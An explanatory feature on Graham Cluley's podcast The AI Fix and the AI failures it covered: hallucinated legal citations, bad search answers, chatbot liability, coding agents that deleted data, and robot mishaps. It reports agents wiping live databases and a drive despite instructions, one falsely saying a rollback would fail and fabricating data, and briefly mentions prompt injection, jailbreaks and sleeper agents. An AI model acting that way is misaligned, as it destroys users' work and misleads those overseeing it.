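# Graham Cluley and The AI Fix on chatbot errors, hallucinations and robot mishaps

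## What was The AI Fix, and what was Cluley's part in it?

The AI Fix is a comic news podcast about artificial intelligence, started by Graham Cluley and Mark Stockley, who both come from computer security. Cluley co-hosted the first 85 episodes, from 15 April 2024 to 27 January 2026. In those episodes, he and Stockley covered many stories of AI going wrong, such as invented case law in court papers, search engines giving dangerous health advice, coding tools that wiped a user's files, and robots that fell over or turned out to be controlled by a person. They also covered a fair number of AI successes.

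Most of the stories concern large language models (LLMs), the programs that power chatbots such as ChatGPT. They are trained on text to predict what comes next. A hallucination is a false statement that an AI system presents as fact, such as a reference to a court case that never existed. LLMs can hallucinate because they predict likely words, whether or not the resulting statements are true. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running code or buying goods, rather than only answering questions.

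### The two hosts

Cluley's career is in security, not in AI research. Graham Cluley's *About* page puts his start in the early 1990s, as the programmer who wrote the first Windows version of Dr Solomon's Anti-Virus Toolkit. SANS's *Graham Cluley*, a profile from a security-training organisation, counts that program among the world's first antivirus products for Windows. He went on to senior posts at two larger antivirus companies, McAfee and Sophos, and while at Sophos he helped found Naked Security, an award-winning blog. Infosecurity Europe, a trade event, added him to its Hall of Fame in 2011. He now works for himself as a conference speaker, with more than 300 talks behind him. (Before any of this he wrote shareware computer games, one of them called Wibbling Wilf.)

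Since December 2016 he has also presented Smashing Security, a weekly podcast about hacking, scams and privacy blunders. By mid-2024 it had passed 370 episodes and had about ten million downloads. So he came to AI with long practice in explaining technical problems to non-technical people. None of these biographies lists any research on how language models work, so he is best read as an experienced reporter of other people's findings.

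Stockley works for the security company ThreatDown. SANS's *Mark Stockley* lists his title there as "Cybersecurity Evangelist" and his subjects as cybersecurity, ransomware and AI. He has also been a guest on Smashing Security. In Smashing Security's *How Hackers Turned AI into Their New Henchmen*, Cluley introduced him as his co-host on The AI Fix.

### How an episode worked

In *Introducing… The AI Fix podcast*, posted on 26 June 2024, Cluley wrote that he had launched the show that week and promised "a humorous look" at AI. But his episode archive, Graham Cluley's *The AI Fix*, dates the first episode to 15 April, about ten weeks earlier, and lists three more at irregular intervals before the announcement. In the first episode, Cluley tried to persuade Stockley that, as its title put it, "AI doesn't exist". From the fifth episode, on 2 July, the pair released an episode almost every week.

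In nearly every episode, the hosts went through a run of short news items and then each told one longer story. The published summaries usually put the longer stories first, because those are the selling points, but the lists of links underneath seem to follow the running order. The list for episode 85 begins with advertising in ChatGPT, a public row between Sam Altman and Elon Musk, robots fighting at a trade show, and the decision of cURL, a software project, to stop paying for bug reports because so many were AI-generated rubbish. It then has several links for Cluley's story, about robots for pets, and ends with two for Stockley's, about the AI researcher Yann LeCun.

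The feed of The AI Fix includes the line "Winner of Best New Podcast 2025", with no mention of who gave the award.

Episode 84, from 20 January 2026, gives an idea of the show's mix. Cluley posted its summary on his site under the title *A hungry ghost trapped in a jar*, and the podcast feed has the same text with ten links, which cover eight items.

Two of the eight links were about failures. One was about Google removing some of its AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries it shows above search results, after they put users' health at risk. The other led to an estimate that employees lose a week and a half a year to correcting AI output.

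Three were advances, or at least good news for the industry. AI had solved a very hard maths problem. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, had taken up "vibe coding", in which a person describes the program they want and lets a model write it. Google had found that a model's answers improve, apparently by a lot, when the user asks the same question twice. That finding could also count as a fault, since it implies that the first answer falls short of what the model can do.

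The hosts joked that the most important question of our age was "Is AI just a hungry ghost trapped in a jar?"

Two items fit none of these headings. In the first, some industry insiders had set up Poison Fountain, a project to spoil the data that AI companies train on, which is sabotage by people rather than a fault in a machine. In the second, the Pentagon was about to connect Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI, to its networks. The hosts asked, "What could possibly go wrong?", but nothing had gone wrong there yet.

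On this count, failures made up a quarter of the episode and advances slightly more. Other episodes focused much more on mishaps. The Christmas special of 23 December 2025 was largely about driverless taxis that had run over a cat, blocked a street and got stuck in a boat parade.

### Cluley's departure and his later coverage of AI

Episode 85 was Cluley's last. His post for it, *ChatGPT gets ads, pets get AI therapists, and everyone's wrong about LLMs*, contains no farewell and gives no reason for leaving. A week later, on 3 February 2026, the credit under episode 86 changed from both names to Stockley's alone, again without explanation. Stockley continued with guests and had hosted four by episode 89, *Stop using 'vibe' passwords, and AI's Dunning-Kruger problem* (2026). Episode 100, released on 14 May 2026, spent about an hour on whether AI will keep people as pets or use them as batteries.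 A directory listing for The AI Fix from early December 2026 lists no later episodes.

Cluley continued to cover AI after he left. His *AI* archive includes a Smashing Security episode from 12 February 2026, a little over two weeks after his departure, titled "AI was not plotting humanity's demise. Humans were". It covered Moltbook, a social network supposedly open only to AI bots, whose members had alarmed people online by founding religions and apparently plotting against mankind. According to the episode, much of this was people pretending to be bots. The episode also warned against vibe coding an app, because security researchers had found it easy to get at the private messages and databases behind such software.

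Much of his 2026 coverage is different, though. In March, he and his guest Carl Miller asked in Smashing Security's *How a cybersecurity boss framed his own employee* whether governments are quietly feeding false material to the language models that people rely on for answers. Smashing Security's *This AI company leaked its own code. It's also built something terrifying* covered two stories about Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. Anthropic had leaked the source code of its coding agent through a basic packaging mistake, and it had built a model, Mythos, that could find and combine software vulnerabilities faster than any human.

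Then came a run of episodes on AI as a burglar's tool, or as the burglar. The summaries on Smashing Security include:

- a paper suggesting that there may be no fix for prompt injection, the trick of hiding instructions in text that an AI system will read (episode 470);
- a worm, built by researchers at the University of Toronto, that used free AI models to work out how to break into each new computer it met (471);
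- a coding assistant that would steal its own company's secrets after reading one booby-trapped bug report (472);
- "JadePuffer", which researchers described as the first ransomware attack that an AI agent ran from start to finish (475).

Cluley introduced what appears to be the bug-report story by telling Smashing Security listeners that "your AI tools can be hijacked to leak passwords", with no phishing email or malware needed. He continued to cover AI through the autumn. His *artificial intelligence* archive lists episodes on AI agents and the banks (5 November) and on AI models as "sleeper agents" (19 November), and an article on New York's ban on chatbot toys (26 November).

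Most of these later stories are about AI that does its job well but for the wrong person, whereas the typical AI Fix story was about a machine that could not do the job. Cluley may have changed his mind about how capable AI is, but Smashing Security is about crime and security, so it would attract stories like these whatever he thought. He also still makes the older sort of complaint. In August 2026 he wrote that AI-generated junk was overwhelming Apple's bug-reporting scheme, the same problem he had covered at cURL in his last AI Fix episode.

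### The show notes as evidence

The written record of most episodes of The AI Fix is the show notes, which contain a summary and a list of links. Podnews' *The AI Fix*, a page from the podcasting news service, marks the podcast's feed as including transcripts, but the show notes don't link to any. This limits what anyone can attribute to Cluley.

The episode summaries are unsigned and belong to both hosts, so readers can tell whose segment it was only when the text names him, as in "Graham explains" or "Graham discovers", rather than using "we" or "your hosts". The summary of episode 84 mentions Cluley only alongside Stockley, so none of its opinions can be attributed to Cluley alone. Even a named segment is limited evidence of the host's own views. In episode 85, Stockley explained why LeCun thinks the whole industry is wrong about LLMs, but neither Stockley nor Cluley necessarily shares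 that opinion.

The jokes also distort the facts. In the title of episode 84, the hungry ghost already had access to the Pentagon's network, but according to the linked article's headline, Grok was due to arrive later that month. In episode 78, Cluley wondered why his career in AI-generated country music had not yet paid for a supermarket lunch. The linked report is about an AI-generated country song that topped a Billboard sales chart, though someone skimming for failures might count the joke as one.

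The links are more useful than the summaries because they lead to the news report or research paper behind each item. The hosts sometimes linked to criticism of a story too. In episode 79, Stockley presented a paper on using poetry to get chatbots to break their safety rules, and the episode's links include an article that dismisses the paper as marketing written by a chatbot.

On 7 August 2025, the week after his long-time co-presenter Carole Theriault announced that she was leaving Smashing Security, Cluley filled the show's slot with a special, *Replit panics, and the AI that will kill you* (2025), using material from The AI Fix. Some of the hosts' words survive in the full transcript on its page. Like others on the site, the transcript comes with a warning that software made it and nobody has checked it. In the opening lines, "Replit", the name of a company that makes a coding agent,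 appears as "Rip Cord". A quotation from these pages is probably close to what Cluley said, but a strange word in one may well be the software's mistake.

The selection of stories is a larger problem than transcription. At least one directory lists The AI Fix as comedy, and two presenters with a weekly show to fill will choose robot failures over the far more common cases where robots work. The notes are good evidence that an incident came to public attention, but not of how often such incidents happen.

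The feed's notes for episodes 77 to 90 list Anthropic as a sponsor, which is awkward for a programme that made fun of AI companies, including Anthropic. There is no sign of gentler treatment in episode 78, where, directly above the sponsor's link, the hosts mocked Anthropic for announcing that it had caught the first autonomous AI spy without offering much evidence. It is unclear when the sponsorship began or ended. The notes for episodes 96 to 100 don't mention it, and the show's host, RedCircle, can swap advertisements in and out of a recording long after its release, so an Anthropic link under an episode from Cluley's time does not prove that Anthropic was paying when he recorded it.

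## How did chatbots' inventions reach courts, newspapers and search results?

Episode 68 of The AI Fix linked to a paper from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, that explains the chatbot errors in many of the show's stories. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives two causes, one for each stage of training. In the first stage, a model learns from a huge amount of text, but some of the facts in it are too rare and arbitrary to learn. In the second, developers refine the model and score it on tests, most of which reward a guess over "I don't know".

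### Rare facts and lucky guesses

The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns that recur throughout their training text, but no pattern connects a person to a date of birth. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language summary of the paper, compares the task to sorting photographs of pets by the pet's birthday, which no amount of training would make possible. A model can still memorise dates that come up often, such as Einstein's birthday. It has difficulty with birthdays that appear only once, perhaps in an obituary, or not at all.

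Kalai and colleagues calculate that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from the first stage of training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of a sample that appears only once to estimate how much is still unseen. For example, a birdwatcher who has seen most species on her list only once can expect to find many new ones.

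The proof treats writing as a harder version of sorting. Take a pile of statements, half of them valid and half of them random errors, and ask which are which. Any language model can do this job after a fashion, if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. A model that sorts badly must then also write badly:

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − V/E − δ

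V and E are the numbers of valid and false statements. A birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so V/E is tiny. The last term, δ, is the gap between how often the model writes statements above the threshold and how often they occur in the training text. Ordinary first-stage training keeps this gap small. So if a model can do no better than chance at telling right from wrong dates for birthdays it has never seen (a sorting error of one half), nearly every such birthday it writes will be wrong.

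The result holds even if every sentence the model learned from was true, and the errors in real training text make matters worse. In episode 49 of The AI Fix, for instance, Cluley explained how a decades-old typo had got into AI training data and from there into scientific papers.

The second cause is easier to see with round numbers. Suppose a test has 100 questions and a model can answer 60 correctly. If it leaves the other 40 blank, it scores 60. If it guesses, with a one-in-ten chance of being right each time, it gets about four more right and scores about 64. It also makes about 36 false statements without losing any points. If each error took off a point, the guessing model would score about 28, and the one that left blanks would still score 60.

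Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used tests of AI models and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question itself. A test might tell the model to answer only if it is more than 90% confident, with nine points off for a mistake. For a threshold of 50% the penalty is one point, and in general it is t/(1 − t) points for a threshold t, so a guess has an expected score of zero when the model's confidence equals t. (The paper gives the penalty for 75% as two points, but its formula gives three.) They want these penalties in the main tests that developers compete on, because one more specialised hallucination test would have little influence alongside all the others.

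OpenAI illustrates the point with two of its own models on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. The older model scores higher on accuracy alone, but if each error lost a point, it would score minus 51 out of 100 and the newer one minus 4.

The two models differ in many ways besides their willingness to guess, so this comparison doesn't prove that the scoring caused the guessing. Blaming the exams is also convenient for an AI company, which chooses which results to advertise. The argument about rare facts is stronger, although the proof of the 20% figure assumes a simplified world in which the facts are random and each can be written in only one way. The paper also argues that hallucination isn't inevitable. A program with a fixed list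 of answers and a calculator, which said "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate, but very few customers would want it.

### The lawyers who asked ChatGPT for precedents

A legal citation is a rare fact in a very regular form. The layout never varies (two names, a volume, a page, a court and a year), so a model can learn it perfectly, but it can't work out from the layout which case is on which page. That is roughly what went wrong in Mata v. Avianca, the best-known case of its kind. Judge P. Kevin Castel's 43-page *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) sets out the events almost day by day.

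Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in February 2022, claiming that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Mata had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, the treaty that governs such claims. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, needed precedents to show that a bankruptcy had paused the time limit for suing.

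His firm's research database gave him only limited access to federal cases. He had heard about ChatGPT from the press and his family, and he assumed that it was "like a super search engine". He first asked it to argue the point, which it did without citing any cases. Then he asked for case law, specific holdings and "more cases". These requests assumed that relevant cases existed, and ChatGPT produced them.

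Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the filing on 1 March under penalty of perjury. LoDuca read it for style and large grammatical errors but did not look up any of the cases, because he trusted Schwartz, whom he had worked with for more than 25 years.

Avianca's lawyers looked for the cases, and on 15 March they told the court that they could not find most of them. LoDuca forwarded their reply to Schwartz without reading it. Schwartz read it but let the filing stand. Castel then ran his own search, and in April he ordered LoDuca to hand over the decisions. LoDuca asked for more time, falsely saying that he was on vacation, when it was Schwartz who was away. On 25 April the two men submitted excerpts that had come from ChatGPT.

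The excerpts look like court opinions at first glance, but reading them reveals errors. *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* starts as a claim over the death of one person named Varghese and becomes a claim by another, who had lost his seat on an overbooked flight. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". The three judges named on it are real, but one of them belongs to a different appeals court, and the docket number belongs to a different case. Another opinion cites itself as precedent.

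Schwartz had already tried and failed to find the full text of *Varghese*. He also asked ChatGPT whether the case was real, and it said yes. His first affidavit implied that this answer had misled him. In his second, he said he had asked the question in May, when he already suspected the case was fake. On 25 May, ten weeks after Avianca's warning, he admitted to the court that the cases were bogus.

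Castel saw nothing improper in a lawyer using a reliable AI tool. He wrote that the record "would look quite different" if the lawyers had owned up in March or April, and he found bad faith because they had avoided the truth and then misled him about it. He ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 between them and to write to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He also dismissed Mata's claim. Above the Law's *ChatGPT Lawyers Get Slap On The Wrist From Court* (2023) noted that he did not refer the lawyers for professional discipline on his own initiative.

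ChatGPT's error would have done little harm if either lawyer had checked the cases it invented before filing, and not much more if they had withdrawn them when Avianca objected. The lawsuit is good evidence that ChatGPT could not be trusted with legal research in early 2023, and at least as good evidence that Schwartz and LoDuca acted irresponsibly.

Stockley told the story on Cluley and Theriault's *Smashing Security podcast #324*, before Castel had ruled. Cluley mostly joked. "No one expects that people are going to check your references, surely," he said, and when Stockley supposed that the other side's lawyers would check, Cluley wondered whether they were "just gonna ask ChatGPT" themselves. Carole Theriault asked why a lawyer wouldn't look up even one of the cases, and whether he should be disbarred. Stockley thought everyone involved had more or less accepted that Schwartz acted in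 good faith, but Castel later ruled that he had not. Stockley also reversed the lawyers' roles, saying that Schwartz had relied on another lawyer's research.

His second example was a law professor who was using ChatGPT to find quotations and thought one from the Supreme Court judge Antonin Scalia sounded odd. The professor asked for a link, but it didn't work. He asked again and got a real news story about something else. When he asked for the full text of the speech, ChatGPT wrote him one. Unlike Schwartz, the professor knew the subject well enough to be suspicious, and he kept asking for something he could check outside the chatbot.

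Cluley's joke about lawyers who check ChatGPT with ChatGPT was still apt in autumn 2025, when episode 73 of The AI Fix covered a lawyer whom a court had caught using AI in the document that explained why he had used AI. The hosts linked to both the news report and the court's decision, Ader v. Ader. Schwartz could plead that he had never used ChatGPT before, but this lawyer, two years later and already under the court's scrutiny, did not have that excuse.

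Three episodes later, The AI Fix covered two US federal judges who blamed AI for imaginary case law. Their failure was worse than Schwartz's in one respect, because when a court makes the mistake, the parties have to notice it and then tell the judge. A lawyer's filing has an opponent with every reason to test it and a judge to rule on the result, and in Mata's case both found the problem within weeks.

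Chatbot text can cause legal problems even without a fake precedent. Episode 83 covered a couple whose marriage a judge had declared invalid because an official wrote the text with ChatGPT. The words may have been harmless but fallen short of what the law requires, which the official was responsible for checking.

### Imaginary books and false accusations

In episode 52 of The AI Fix, Cluley shared an AI-generated summer reading list that the Chicago Sun-Times had printed, which included books that don't exist. Invented books are about the easiest kind of hallucination to catch, since anyone with a library catalogue can look up a title in seconds, but neither the list's compiler nor the newspaper did so.

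A reader who looks for one of those books loses an afternoon at worst. Episode 7 had linked to a more worrying case, AI-generated mushroom foraging guides on sale at Amazon. Beginners buy such guides because they can't tell the mushrooms apart, so they would struggle to spot a mistake.

The consultancy Deloitte had to partly refund the Australian government for a report with apparent AI-generated errors, which the show covered in episode 72. Deloitte is fairly clearly to blame, because a government that pays a large firm for a report is paying partly for someone to check it. The refund suggests that Deloitte largely agreed.

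False statements about living people are harder to put right. In episode 43 the hosts covered a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as a murderer. Facts about most private individuals are rare in Kalai's sense. The person's name may appear once or never in a model's training data, so a model asked for a biography may make up the details. It was nobody's job to check this answer, which went straight from the model to the user, as it does with customer-service chatbots. A stranger who asked about the same man would have had no particular reason to doubt it. OpenAI designed the service that way, so OpenAI is mostly responsible. Episode 7 had already linked to a report of an Australian mayor who was preparing what would be the world's first defamation suit over ChatGPT's output.

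In episode 23 Cluley told a story "involving a murder, a moth, and an AI journalist". He linked to a report on an AI-powered news site that had accidentally accused a district attorney of murder, and to a letter from the publisher of Hoodline, a news site, about its move to "hybrid content". District attorneys often appear in murder stories as prosecutors, so the software may have confused the roles rather than invented the accusation. A human editor would probably have questioned the sentence. A site that publishes machine-written news under its own name is responsible for checking it, whether or not it employs an editor.

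Episode 30 covered a false headline from Apple's AI, after which journalists urged the company to drop the feature. Apple's AI introduced the error after the original reporting, so even flawless reporting and careful editing by the publisher would not have prevented it.

### Search results and the fake idiom

Google's AI Overviews brought the same problem to people who had not chosen to use a chatbot. Google rolled out the summaries to American users in May 2024, and within weeks Fortune (2024) reported several bad ones. They included a recommendation to mix an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue into pizza sauce, praise for running with scissors as cardio exercise, and an answer to a reporter that included the words "eating the right rocks can be good for you".

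The second episode of The AI Fix linked to the launch, but the show's notes never mention the glue. The hosts may well have joked about it on air, since it was their kind of story, but the written record doesn't show it.

The advice on rocks apparently came from an article in The Onion, a satirical newspaper. ChatGPT made up the airline decisions in Mata's case, whereas Google's system seems to have found a real page and treated a joke as fact, which Kalai and colleagues would class as "garbage in, garbage out". A summary can also make checking harder, because people who see a link to The Onion know to expect satire, but they lose that warning when the same words appear as Google's own answer.

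These errors are more serious when they involve health advice. Episode 84 of The AI Fix covered Google's removal of some risky health summaries. Google was right to remove them, but it did so after the public had seen them, and it kept the feature that produced them. Google had in effect written the answers and put them at the top of the page, so it had the first duty to check them, especially since users who are ill and worried are poorly placed to do so.

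Dangerous AI answers also come from outside Google. In *Smashing Security podcast #430*, Cluley covered a man who ended up in hospital after ChatGPT told him to season his food with what the episode's summary calls pesticide (the title suggests it was bromide). No doctor or editor checked the answer before it reached him.

In episode 55 of The AI Fix, Google's AI mistook 2025 for 2024. The current year is widely known, so rare facts can't explain every search error. A more likely cause here is that a model learns from text written before its release, when the year was different. Cluley had already reported, in episode 36, that adding a swear word to a search made Google's AI summaries disappear.

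Cluley's most useful contribution on the subject came in *The AI Fix #83*, two weeks before he left the show. He admitted that he had taken up lying to LLMs, and described how a journalist had tested several chatbots with an idiom the journalist had invented. The chatbots should have replied that the idiom didn't seem to exist, but according to the headline of the article Cluley linked to, only one did.

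The test checks for the habit that Kalai and colleagues describe, because no guess can be right. It is a little unfair, since asking what a saying means implies that the saying exists, and plenty of people would politely try to explain it. But Schwartz's requests rested on the same kind of assumption, as do many ordinary searches by people who have misremembered something. One invented phrase can't show how often chatbots bluff or which is the most honest in general, but anyone can quickly try the test on the chatbot they use, provided they first check that the phrase really is new.

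## What went wrong when AI dealt with customers, ran code or moved machines?

The invented court cases and books did most of their harm after a person had passed them on. A customer-service chatbot can do harm directly, because people reasonably assume it speaks for the organisation that runs it. Coding agents and robots can delete files or knock someone down before anyone has had a chance to check.

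### Chatbots that spoke for an organisation

In episode 30, The AI Fix linked to a report that New York City's chatbot was telling businesses to break the law. The city had launched it in 2023 to explain its rules to business owners. When reporters from The Markup, a news site, tested it a few months later, it told them that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips, landlords could refuse tenants who pay with housing vouchers, and shops could refuse cash. All three are illegal in New York. The city kept the chatbot online with stronger warnings to check its answers.

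Episode 56 covered a smaller error by WhatsApp's AI helper. A man waiting for a train in the north of England asked it for the rail company's phone number, and it gave him a stranger's private mobile number. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, pointed out that the number was on the stranger's website and began with the same five digits as the rail company's. The error was probably the same kind of hallucination as the fake legal citations.

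In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Christopher Rivers of a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia wrote the clearest ruling on who should pay for a chatbot's mistake. The ruling came out two months before the first episode of The AI Fix, and the show's notes don't mention it.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, reduced prices for people travelling because of a death in the family. It replied that anyone who had "already travelled" could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the words "bereavement fares" in its answer linked to a page on the same website where the airline said it would not consider requests made after the trip. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, from Vancouver to Toronto and back, and applied for the reduced rate within a week.

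Air Canada refused, although one of its staff admitted in an email that the chatbot had used "misleading words". Before the tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this as an argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just part of Air Canada's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

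The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the right answer by following the link. Rivers replied that it had not explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. Finally, the airline relied on the terms of its contract with passengers, but it never gave Rivers a copy. He found that Air Canada had committed negligent misrepresentation because it had not taken reasonable care to make its statements accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on them and lost money.

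He awarded 812.02 Canadian dollars: $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees. (The damages should have been $670.88. Rivers made two ten-dollar slips in adding up the fares and taxes, both of them in the airline's favour.)

A small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts, but the reasoning in this one would apply equally to New York's chatbot or Meta's. The case is much weaker as evidence about language models, because Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how its chatbot worked, and Moffatt used it almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The chatbot may have been an older, scripted program that repeated an out-of-date policy, in which case a person wrote the false answer.

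### Agents that deleted data

Cluley presented two stories about coding agents that destroyed a user's data. The one in episode 61 happened in July 2025 to Jason Lemkin, a software investor who was vibe coding an app with Replit's agent. He had been working with the agent for nine days, and both the app and its database of business contacts were on Replit, according to *Replit CEO: What really happened*, an article linked in the episode and quoted in the Spanish blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*.

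Lemkin had ordered a code freeze, which barred the agent from changing anything without his permission. The agent then ran commands that wiped the live database. *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, a Tom's Hardware article also linked from the episode, reports that the database held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

The freeze was only an instruction in a chat, and the agent still had the access to delete live data. A proper code freeze removes that access so nobody can make a change by accident. Replit had given Lemkin no way to remove it.

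The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier version of the data, would not work. It did work, and he got his data back, according to Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025). SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) adds that the agent had fabricated reports and user data.

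Press reports described all this as panic, lying and a confession, largely because the agent used those terms itself when Lemkin questioned it. But an agent's account of its own behaviour is also generated text, and can be as wrong as anything else a language model writes. The agent wrote, "I destroyed months of work in seconds," although Lemkin had been using it for only nine days. The false statement about the rollback did more practical harm than the dramatic apology, because a less persistent customer might have believed it and given up.

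Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded with new safeguards, including separating the development database from the live one and adding a mode in which the agent can discuss changes but not make them. These were the right fixes because they limit what the agent can do even when it ignores instructions. Lemkin kept using Replit after what he called "mega improvements".

The other story, in episode 80, was about Antigravity, Google's coding tool. According to the AI Incident Database's *Google Antigravity Reportedly Deleted User's Entire D*, it happened on 27 November 2025 to a man identified as Tassos M. He was building an app and asked the agent to clear the project's cache, a folder of temporary files. It ran this command:

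`rmdir /s /q d:\`

On Windows, `rmdir` removes a folder, `/s` includes everything inside it, and `/q` (for "quiet") skips the confirmation prompt. The command should have ended with the location of the cache folder, but it ended with `d:\`, the whole drive. Files deleted this way don't go to the recycle bin.

TechRadar's *Google's Antigravity AI deleted a developer's drive and then apologized* partly blames Turbo mode, a setting that lets the agent run commands without asking first. The agent apologised and suggested recovery software, which mostly failed. Slashdot's *Google's Vibe Coding Platform Deletes Entire Drive* (2025) reported that Tassos, the drive's owner, had copies of most of the files on another drive. Google said it was aware of the report and was investigating.

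Tassos was more exposed than Lemkin, because he had switched off the confirmation step that might have stopped the deletion. But Google offered that setting and allowed a tool working on one project to erase a whole drive. This broke the very old security rule of least privilege, under which a program should have only the access its task requires. The lesson in the summary of episode 61 was instead that you should never ask a vibe-coding app to "clean up" your project. That advice is sensible and fits the Antigravity case exactly, but it wouldn't have helped Lemkin, who had asked his agent to do nothing.

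Cluley's other segments suggest he was also thinking about access. In episode 74 he wondered whether anyone should trust an AI browser with their passwords, credit card "or, frankly, anything at all", and in episode 80 he asked what happens "when we hand real power to agentic AIs".

The same kind of accident happened after he left the show, with a newer model and worse consequences. *Company Database Deleted by AI Agent* (Alger, 2026) reports that in spring 2026 an agent deleted the live database of the company PocketOS, along with its backups, in nine seconds. SC Media's *AI coding agent deletes production database in seconds* identifies the agent as Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in a test environment when a login failed, and it used an access token that also worked on the live system.

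IANS's *I Violated Every Principle* (2026), a commentary from a security research firm, blames people for giving the agent too much access and for keeping the backups within its reach. One of the firm's experts concludes that "AI guardrails are not true security controls", meaning that telling an agent to behave well doesn't replace a system that blocks the deletion. That seems right, but it slightly understates the agent's fault, since a competent junior programmer with the same token would probably have asked someone before deleting anything.

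Nobody knows how often agents do this, and some reports are impossible to check. *CRITICAL BUG*, for instance, a post on Google's developer forum, describes Antigravity erasing a user's entire hard drive on 21 July 2026, eight months after Tassos's case. If the account is accurate, Google had still not made that kind of deletion impossible.

### Anthropic's unprofitable shop

In episode 58, Stockley described an agent that could do less damage because its owner had set it up as an experiment. In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, which they called Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices, emailed suppliers and chatted with customers, while people filled the shelves.

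Claudius lost money, and the value of its business fell from about $1,000 to less than $800, according to Anthropic's write-up, *Project Vend* (2025). A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs about $15 online, but Claudius didn't take the offer. It gave a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who made up nearly all of its customers. After a customer asked for a tungsten cube, it stocked up on metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. For a while it asked customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist.

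Nearly all of these are errors of judgement, which a test with right and wrong answers would miss. Claudius could find suppliers and hold a polite conversation, but its customers kept talking it into bad deals. Developers train chatbots to be helpful, and a shopkeeper who always does what customers ask will soon run out of money. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius, but thought better tools and instructions would fix many of the faults. In a second phase, with newer models and stricter procedures, the shop mostly stopped losing money.

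The experiment covers one shop and one model, with customers who enjoyed teasing the model. It is still better evidence than the deletion stories in one way, because Anthropic published the whole month's result, including what worked, and had no obvious reason to make its own product look worse.

### Robots that fell, and robots with people behind them

The notes for episodes 33, 58, 65 and 77 describe robots falling over. The one in episode 77, a Russian robot, walked on stage to the theme from *Rocky* at its public debut in November 2025, then staggered and fell on its face. In episode 61, a fighting robot called DeREK thrashed about while hanging from a frame. Cix Liv, who runs the company behind it, explained that his team had switched on full-body control software while the robot's feet were off the ground. The software balances the robot by pushing against the floor, and without a floor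 its corrections only made the robot swing harder.

These failures have little to do with hallucination, and they are weak evidence of overdeployment, because a robot that falls over at its launch is not yet in use. DeREK could easily have hurt someone, though, and its team could have prevented that risk by testing the software at low power.

Other robots on the show worked well because a person was controlling them through teleoperation. In *The AI Fix #20*, Cluley introduced Tesla's humanoid Optimus as "the robot that can't be trusted to fold a t-shirt". Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, had posted a video of Optimus folding a shirt, and viewers spotted an operator's hand at the edge of the picture, making the same movements. Musk then said the robot couldn't yet do it autonomously. At a Tesla event in October 2024, several Optimus robots served drinks and chatted with guests, again with remote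 help from staff.

The summary of episode 75 joked that NEO, a home robot from the company 1X, "really does have a person inside it". When the $20,000 robot can't do a chore alone, a 1X employee wearing a virtual-reality headset can control it from elsewhere, with the owner's permission. 1X was open about this, so buyers could decide whether to let a stranger see inside their homes, whereas Tesla's guests mostly had to work out or ask whether a person was controlling the robots.

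Humans secretly doing the work credited to AI was Cluley's oldest theme. His argument in the first episode that AI doesn't exist relied partly on Amazon's cashierless shops, which used many more human checkers than shoppers had supposed. In episode 47 he covered a shopping app whose "AI" turned out to be workers in the Philippines, and whose founder US prosecutors had charged with fraud. The main problem in such cases was how the technology was described. A hidden operator makes a machine look more capable than it is, so people may buy it or invest in it for work it can't do. It is also easy to be fooled. According to the notes for episode 28, one of the show's own hosts had believed a Tesla video of a robot catching a ball.

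### Collisions and Waymo's safety record

A few machines hit people. In episode 17, a delivery robot knocked over a pedestrian, and the company offered promo codes as an apology. Episode 16 linked to an account of a more serious case, in which a driverless taxi from Cruise, then owned by General Motors, dragged a woman 20 feet along a San Francisco street in October 2023. A human driver had hit her first and thrown her into the taxi's path. The taxi struck her and stopped, but its software misread the collision and tried to pull over with her underneath.

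The 2025 Christmas special featured Kit Kat, a well-known San Francisco shop cat run over that October by a car from Waymo, Google's sister company. The special linked to an article based on video of the accident. The cat went under the front of the stopped car, and a woman crouched down to coax it out. The car then drove off. Most human drivers would have waited to find out what she was doing.

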